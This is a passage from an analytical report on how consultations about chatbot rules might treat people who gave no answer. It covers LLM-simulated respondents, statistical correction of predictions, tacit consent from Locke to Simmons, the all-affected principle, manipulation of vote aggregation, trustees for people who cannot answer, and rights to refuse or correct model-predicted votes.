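Simulated people tend to agree with one another more than real people do. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) recorded its hypotheses in advance and compared simulated answers with real ones from 2026. The simulated respondents put 22 questions in roughly the right order by average answer, with a correlation of 0.71, but their answers varied less than real people's. They also failed to reproduce differences between ideological groups. In a pilot on data from 2024, they got the direction of those differences right on only 12 of 32 questions, fewer than expected by chance.

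Other methods have this problem too. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026), language models kept about 85% of the variance in real answers, while a random forest, a common statistical method, kept 72%. Any method that gives each person her most likely answer will lose variety, as in the example of proposal B. Although the language models kept more of the variance, the researchers judged them too inaccurate to replace a survey.

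People whose views differ from the model's predictions lose the most. If a minority makes up 10% of the population and the model assigns all its members the majority's opinion, overall accuracy falls by at most 10 percentage points, but the minority's view disappears. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025), a proposal to let AI vote on behalf of small investors, cites evidence that models predict the views of majority groups better than those of minorities and sometimes caricature minorities. It also cites a study in which giving the model more personal information reduced this bias, but people who gave no input have not supplied that information.

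Overall scores can hide these errors even in recent models. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found differences between groups of respondents that the total score did not show. It also found that changing how much GPT-5.4 reasoned before answering moved its average scores by 0.37 standard deviations, about four times the variation between repeated runs. An organiser who used such a model to represent absent people could change those people's apparent views by adjusting how much the model reasons.

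### When a stand-in is better than leaving people out

Organisers who reject stand-ins still have to assume something about the missing people when they estimate total support. A stand-in improves that estimate if it is closer to the silent group's true average than the alternative assumption, even if it is wrong about some individuals. Leaving out the people silent on B assumes that 80% of them would agree, the same share as among those who answered. If a model predicts 60% instead, it is more accurate than leaving them out whenever the true figure is below 70%.

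Stand-ins are most likely to help when people who gave no input differ from participants in known ways that also affect their views. Weighting and multilevel regression can handle many such cases, but a language model can also guess people's views on a question nobody has asked before. In the European study, Claude was more accurate than the specialised model on new questions. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), based on earlier work by Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, found that models trained on people's policy choices tended to predict individuals' choices better than a rule that used only political orientation.

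Like weighting, though, stand-ins based on traits can't correct for people who stay silent because of the view they hold. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, accept predicted votes as an aid to discussion but warn against using them for binding decisions. (Whether anyone may be represented without agreeing to it is a separate question.)

Real answers can correct some of a model's errors. In the test with 22 questions, training the model on an earlier round of the survey helped it predict which questions divided people most, but it still underestimated how divided they were. Another approach, prediction-powered inference, leaves the model alone and corrects its total:

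corrected estimate = average prediction for everyone + average of (real answer − prediction) among respondents

Suppose a model predicts that 18 of the 20 people who answered on B would agree, as would 52 of the 80 who didn't answer. Its estimate for all 100 is 70%. Only 16 of the 20 actually agreed, so the model was 10 points too high for them, and subtracting 10 points from the overall estimate gives 60%. This correction assumes that the model was also 10 points too high for the 80 who didn't answer. If it was 30 points too high for them, only 28 of the 80 would agree, and true support would be 44%.

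*Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) warns that the method does not by itself fix bias from non-response, and that the correction can be unstable for small groups. Organisers can correct the predictions for silent people only if they get answers from some of those people. They could pick 20 of the 80 at random and persuade all 20 to reply. Those replies would give an unbiased but imprecise estimate without any model. The predictions would make it more precise only if they tracked the differences between individuals, which models have predicted least well from traits alone.

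## When may silence be taken as consent, and who may speak for the silent?

A model may correctly predict that a silent person would agree to a proposal, but that doesn't mean she has agreed to it. Consent changes what other people may do. When a homeowner agrees to let her neighbour cut down her tree, she gives him a permission that a good guess about her answer wouldn't have given him.

Philosophers have long argued about whether silence can count as consent. In the seventeenth century, John Locke held that a government's authority rests on the consent of the people it governs. Few people had ever promised to obey, so Locke relied on "tacit" consent. He thought anyone gives this by owning land in a country, lodging in a house there or travelling on its roads, which means a traveller could consent without knowing it.

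Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, calls unintentional consent "a patent absurdity". Consent is attractive as a basis for authority because it protects people from becoming bound unknowingly or against their will, and Locke's version removes that protection. But Simmons accepts that silence can be real consent. In his example, a chairman proposes moving a board meeting from Thursday to Tuesday at 8:00 and asks for objections. Nobody speaks, so the members have agreed to the change and must attend. Simmons sets five conditions for treating silence in this way:

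1. The person knows what is going on and that her consent is at issue.
2. She has a reasonable period in which to object, and knows how to do it.
3. She knows when that period ends.
4. Objecting is reasonably easy.
5. Objecting would not have extremely harmful consequences for her.

Objecting would be too hard if board members could do it only by doing a back handspring. The consequences would be too severe if the chairman were also the local magistrate and jailed anyone who objected. Being nervous about speaking up, or afraid of losing a lift to the station, would not invalidate consent given by silence.

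Some philosophers have tried to defend Locke's idea by arguing that people can leave. In Plato's *Crito*, the laws of Athens tell Socrates that any citizen who dislikes them may go elsewhere with his property, so staying amounts to agreement. David Hume compared this to telling a man who was carried onto a ship asleep that he consents to the captain's rule because he could jump into the sea. Simmons adds that even generous help with emigration would not fully solve the problem, because people can't take their home, family and friends with them. Leaving a chatbot is usually much easier than leaving a country, but a pupil whose school district uses an AI tutor, or a patient whose hospital uses AI to decide who is treated first, can't easily avoid the system's rules.

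Simmons also distinguishes consent, which is an act, from approval, which is an attitude. A board member may dislike the new time and still consent to it, while one who slept through the question has not consented, even if the new time suits her. Opinion polls and simulated voters estimate attitudes, so at best they can establish that someone would have consented if asked. Simmons says this may "imply consent" but is not consent.

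People can also have obligations they never agreed to. Someone who joins a baseball game may have to accept the umpire's decisions out of fairness to the other players. Similarly, people who benefit from a chatbot may owe it to others to follow reasonable rules of use, but the developer can't infer from this duty which rules they would choose.

Largely because of Simmons, most political philosophers have stopped trying to base authority on actual consent, but tacit consent still has defenders. *Tacit consent and political legitimacy* (Cíbik, 2022) defines it as the absence of active dissent instead of linking it to residence. *Locke, Simmons, and Consent* (Davis, 2017) treats it as a reasonable presumption of consent that evidence can overturn. Neither approach would help much with a consultation that most affected people have never heard of, because they can't dissent from it or correct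 a presumption before it is used against them.

### Three silences compared

The table applies Simmons's conditions to a diplomat who doesn't object to a draft, a participant who skips a statement on a consultation website, and a chatbot user who never rates an answer.

| Condition | Diplomat | Website participant | Chatbot user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows her consent is at issue | Yes | No | No |
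| Has time to object and knows how | Usually | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Knows when the time ends | Yes | Rarely | No |
| Can object easily | Yes | Yes, to a few statements | Yes |
| Faces no severe cost | Usually | Usually | Usually |

Diplomats use a "silence procedure" to adopt texts without a meeting. The chair sends every delegation a draft and a deadline, and the draft passes if nobody objects in time. In 2020, when the pandemic prevented normal meetings, the UN General Assembly used this procedure with a deadline of at least 72 hours. Delegations know the rule and can stop a draft with a short message. But a small delegation may not have the staff to study a long text in three days, and a country that depends on a powerful neighbour may be afraid to object.

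Brito Vieira (2020) gives a similar example in *Representing Silence in Politics*. When a wedding congregation hears "speak now or forever hold your peace", its silence has a clear meaning because everyone knows the convention. In both cases, people consent to let something go ahead, whether or not they like it.

Consultation websites rarely have a convention that silence means consent. On Polis, most missing votes are on statements the participant never saw. A participant who saw a statement and closed the page hadn't been told that this would count as agreement. Organisers could announce that they will treat every unanswered statement as approved after a set date, but objecting would then take a lot of work. Gelauff's median participant took about eight seconds per vote. At that pace, voting on all 275 statements in Anthropic's consultation would take about 37 minutes. Affected people who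 never visited the website wouldn't see the announcement.

A chatbot user who ignores the rating buttons has no reason to think anyone is asking for her consent. She may have been satisfied, found the answer too poor to bother with, or never noticed the buttons, so a developer who counted her silence as approval would be guessing.

A counting method can satisfy the formal voting rule "who is silent consents" without meeting any of Simmons's conditions.

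### Exclusion, trust or refusal?

Brito Vieira describes two traditional views of what political silence means. Pluralists such as the political scientist Robert Dahl regarded much of it as rational, because people who are content or indifferent can leave politics to others. Participatory democrats see it as a sign of exclusion and want to give people more chances to speak. According to Brito Vieira, both views treat silent people as absent from politics, which makes it easy to ignore why they are silent.

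Brito Vieira distinguishes silences of omission, which come from being unable to speak or believing that nobody will listen, from silences of commission, which are deliberate. An example of deliberate silence is the Irish republican party Sinn Féin's refusal since 1917 to take the seats it wins in the UK Parliament, because it rejects that parliament's authority over Ireland. The two kinds can overlap. For example, someone who stops voting in protest may give up on politics after years without change.

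People can also seem silent when others haven't listened. In a 2017 Pew survey, 82% of Americans supported paid maternity leave, but the issue had stayed off the political agenda for years, as if the public did not care.

Sean Gray is more sceptical that observers can work out what silence means. In an essay in *The Nature of Silence and its Democratic Possibilities* (Brito Vieira, Jung and colleagues, 2019), he discusses a story by Albert Camus in which workers return to their jobs after a failed strike and say nothing. Their boss thinks they are angry with him, but the workers feel there is nothing left to say. Gray argues that the audience decides what a silence means, and that a powerful audience can choose whichever meaning suits it. People may also keep quiet to protect their jobs, and an observer can't reliably distinguish this from a free choice. Gray therefore thinks people must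 have a chance to explain themselves and challenge misreadings of their silence.

Brito Vieira answers this kind of worry by arguing that votes are ambiguous too. A vote for a party may express support, habit or dislike of its rival, and context can make a silence clearer than a vote, as it does with weddings and Sinn Féin. But an empty cell in a vote matrix comes with very little context, so Gray's caution seems more appropriate there.

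Politicians and activists have often claimed to know what silent people want. President Richard Nixon appealed to a "silent majority" to rally conservative voters against anti-war protesters. In the 1960s, Black Power groups in Chicago and other cities said that black residents were the real silenced majority, while the civil rights leader Roy Wilkins appealed to a "silent middle" against them. Alexis de Tocqueville observed in the nineteenth century that parties without a majority among voters claim to find one among people who abstained and, failing that, among people who had no right to vote. Such claims are hard to disprove because the people they describe have said nothing.

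Brito Vieira proposes two tests for anyone who claims to represent the silent. First, the representative must put the silent people's interests first and give reasons for any disagreement with them. Second, the representative must help them take part instead of merely acting in their place. A Black Power leader who organised residents and ran political education programmes could pass both tests. In 2016 Donald Trump claimed "I am your voice" and "I alone can fix it", which left his supporters little to do but follow him.

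A model that predicts silent people's votes has one advantage over a politician who claims to speak for them, because its predictions are specific enough for researchers to compare with real answers. But it does nothing to help people take part, and its effects may be very different for residents who left the same question blank. A predicted vote might bring the interests of a resident who has given up on being heard back into the count. It would override the decision of a resident who is boycotting the consultation, and it would count a vote from a resident who meant to leave the question to neighbours she trusts.

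A "none of the above" button helps some people make their refusal clear. In Colombia, a win for the blank vote can force a new election without the original candidates. But Brito Vieira notes that people who cast blank votes tend to be well educated and politically knowledgeable, while abstainers are more often poor or marginalised. A "refuse" button on a consultation would probably have the same bias, and the remaining empty cells would be no easier to interpret.

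### Who counts as affected?

The share of affected people who are silent depends on who counts as affected. The all-affected principle holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace it to a maxim in Roman law and quote Dahl, who thought it was probably the best general principle of inclusion. Dahl also saw that it could have strange implications. A friend from Latin America had suggested to him, half seriously, that his people should vote in US elections because the results affected them so much.

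In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), Robert Goodin argued that the principle of including everyone affected by a decision can't cover only the people it actually affects. Who they are depends on what the voters decide, but the organisers need to know who may vote before the decision is made. Suppose a consultation asks whether a chatbot should decline questions about medication. A yes would affect people who needed quick advice, while a no would affect people who receive bad advice, and perhaps their children. The organisers would have to include everyone whom either outcome might affect.

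Goodin extended this to the choice of which questions and options to put to a vote. Almost anyone could be affected by something that might be on the agenda, so the principle, taken to its conclusion, would give everyone "a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere". Goodin recognised that this was impossible and suggested that international law might instead compensate people for harm from decisions in which they had no say.

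Goodin still defends a much wider franchise. In *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, he argues that it once made sense for neighbours to vote together because they dealt with each other most often, most deeply and on the widest range of matters. Now that governments and companies can greatly affect people far away, he thinks distance is a poor reason to deny someone a vote.

A critic can accept Goodin's reasoning and still reject the principle. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that his broad interpretation is the only coherent one, but that a principle including nearly everyone can't serve its original purpose of setting boundaries. It also questions why people with very different stakes should have equal votes. The problem also arises in more local decisions. *Democracy for the 21th century* (2015) asks who the relevant voters would be for a democratic solution to the conflict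 in Northern Ireland.

The choice of boundary also changes what a vote count seems to show. The running example has assumed that proposals A and B affect 100 people. If they affect 1,000 and nobody else answers, the neutral default gives A 51.2% support and B 50.6%. Without any assumption about the silent, support for A could be anywhere from 4.2% to 98.2%. Leaving out the silent still gives 70% for A and 80% for B, but those figures now describe only 6% and 2% of the affected people. If "affected" means almost everyone on Earth, the neutral default will make nearly every question look evenly balanced.

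Fung and Gray describe uses of the principle that are less demanding than giving all distant people a vote. It can be used to flag decisions that harm people who have no influence over them. People can also have influence without a vote, for example through a right to speak or a requirement that decision-makers review the effects on them. A developer could adopt these uses without persuading a billion people to answer a survey.

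### How organisers can tilt the count

In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum (2024) divides the design of any system that combines people's values into three questions: whose values count (standing), how the system finds out those values (measurement), and how it combines them (aggregation). Designers can't settle these questions by asking what society wants, because they first need to decide who belongs to society and how to count its members' answers.

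Each question gives designers a chance to tilt the result. They could give standing only to groups likely to agree with them, ask loaded questions, or draw voting districts that favour one side. They could also pick one of several reasonable designs because it produces the result they want. In the running example, an organiser who prefers A can count silence as neutral, one who prefers B can leave the silent out, and both can give a respectable reason.

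Other people can manipulate the result after the rules are fixed. They can tell opponents the wrong voting day, pressure them to change their values or, at the extreme, kill them. Baum's use of "manipulation" also covers harmless activities such as teaching ethics or encouraging people to vote, so calling something manipulation doesn't show that it is wrong. If only living people have standing, the count remains accurate even after opponents are murdered. Designers therefore need an ethical standard that doesn't come from the count.

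Baum's main historical example is the genocide of Indigenous peoples. Without it, they would probably make up a much larger share of the population of the Americas. Baum says that Indigenous peoples tend to place more value on nonhumans and future generations than other populations. A representative survey of people alive today would therefore still reflect past violence. The response rate would not reveal this, because the missing people are not counted as non-respondents.

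Artificial voters could cause the opposite problem. If AI systems had standing, someone could create a majority by copying software. Simulated voters who stand in for absent people pose a milder version of this risk, because whoever runs the model controls many votes at once.

### Those who cannot answer

Infants, most animals and people who are not yet born can't answer a consultation about a chatbot's rules. Their silence isn't evidence of what would be good for them, and there are no similar respondents whose answers could serve as a guide. The usual proposal is a trustee, a person who argues or votes on their behalf.

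Infants have no views on medication advice, so their trustee can't predict their votes and has to judge their interests instead, such as avoiding a wrong dose. Baum notes that a system that serves interests isn't combining people's values, because something can be good for a person who doesn't value it. Researchers also can't check a simulated infant against real infants' answers, as they can with simulated adults.

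Toby Rollo, another contributor to the exchange edited by Brito Vieira and colleagues, warns against relying on proxies too quickly. Many children and people with communicative or cognitive disabilities influence the people around them through their actions, but institutions that focus on speech often overlook this and rely on self-appointed representatives. A person who can't use a voting website may still be able to express a preference with pictures or with help from someone she knows, and appointing a trustee doesn't remove the need to find out whether she can.

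Future people are the hardest case. Tännsjö argues in *Future People, the All Affected Principle* that we can't affect people who live several generations from now, so excluding them from today's decisions doesn't violate the all-affected principle. A common argument for this kind of view is that our decisions change who will be born, so those people can't say a different decision would have made them better off. Many people will find Tännsjö's conclusion hard to accept when they think of dangerous waste or a ruined climate. Even if Tännsjö is right about the principle, there may be other reasons to protect future people.

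It is also unclear how much power a trustee should have. Suppose 20 of the 80 people who gave no answer on B are infants, and their trustee casts one vote for each. B had 16 votes in favour and 4 against. If the trustee opposes it, B loses by 24 to 16, and one person has reversed the result among those who answered. If the trustee has only one vote, the infants count for less than other people. Giving the trustee a right to be heard and to receive a written reply, like the weaker forms of influence that Fung and Gray describe, would avoid choosing between these voting rules. However, it could make the infants' interests easy to dismiss.

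A trustee for children can pass Brito Vieira's tests by putting the children's interests first and involving them more as they grow up. A trustee for people in the next century can pass only the first test, and those people can't complain in time if the trustee does the job badly, so someone else must be able to challenge the trustee's judgement.

### Votes in someone else's name

Most of the silent people in this report could have answered for themselves, which makes it harder to justify answering for them. Grossi objects to imputation because it attributes attitudes to participants without their agreement. One reply is that every way of treating a blank assumes something about the person who left it. Even leaving her out assumes she resembles the people who answered.

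This reply is right about estimates of total support, but it doesn't apply to everything organisers might publish. They can report that 16 of the 20 people who answered on B agreed without assuming anything about the other 80. Someone makes an assumption when they present 80% as the view of all 100 people or act as if it were. The reply also leaves out the difference between a group and a person. An estimate that 60% of the silent would agree doesn't attribute a view to any one of them. But an organiser who enters "agree" in a particular resident's row attributes that view to her, and might show the answer to others or use it to place her in an opinion group.

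Grossi's objection is therefore strongest against filling in individual cells. He suggests that platforms could avoid having to do this by choosing better questions or estimating the totals directly. He also argues that nobody can in practice replicate the computation behind a large language model's output, so organisers can't properly justify that output to the people it affects. For important decisions, he would usually prefer a simpler algorithm, even if it performs somewhat worse.

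Revel and Pénigaud have another reason for keeping predicted votes out of binding decisions. They argue that a group has no single will independent of the method used to find it. Polls, votes and AI summaries can offer only reasonable representations of the group, and people should be able to recognise themselves in these representations and question them. If a person finds a view attributed to her that she doesn't hold, she has good reason to say that the representation has failed.

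People can't usually refuse to be represented. A member of parliament speaks for residents who voted for someone else, and a pollster's estimate covers people who declined to take part. But voters can remove a member of parliament, and a pollster doesn't cast votes for anyone. Jeremy Bentham mocked a judge who said that the people had given "virtual" consent to the law. In Bentham's version, which Simmons quotes, a ruler of Morocco assures his subjects that their laws come from "your virtual representative, and I am he". Letting a model vote for someone who can neither choose nor dismiss it raises much the same problem. The case for a right to refuse representation by a model is strongest when the prediction concerns a named person, counts towards a binding decision and replaces an answer that person could have given.

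Such a right would be useless to people who don't know about the prediction, so organisers would first need to tell each person that a model may vote for her, what it has predicted and when the vote becomes final. They can do this for registered participants but not for affected people whose names they don't know.

The second remedy is to let people correct the prediction. The European Union's data protection law already gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected, and gives special protection to data about political opinions. But not correcting a prediction is also a form of silence. Most Habermolt users, for example, left the opinion an agent had written for them unchanged, which would count as consent only if Simmons's conditions were met. Davis's rebuttable presumption would need the same safeguards.

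People could also withdraw so that the model no longer votes for them. This respects their refusal, but dropping them from the count can distort the result. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 52 of the 80 people silent on B would agree, which puts total support at 68%. Twenty of the 80 then withdraw because they distrust the model, and 15 of those 20 oppose B. Of the 100 participants, 80 remain and 63 of them agree, so B's support appears to rise to 79%. Organisers can prevent this by keeping the 20 in the total and listing them as having declined.
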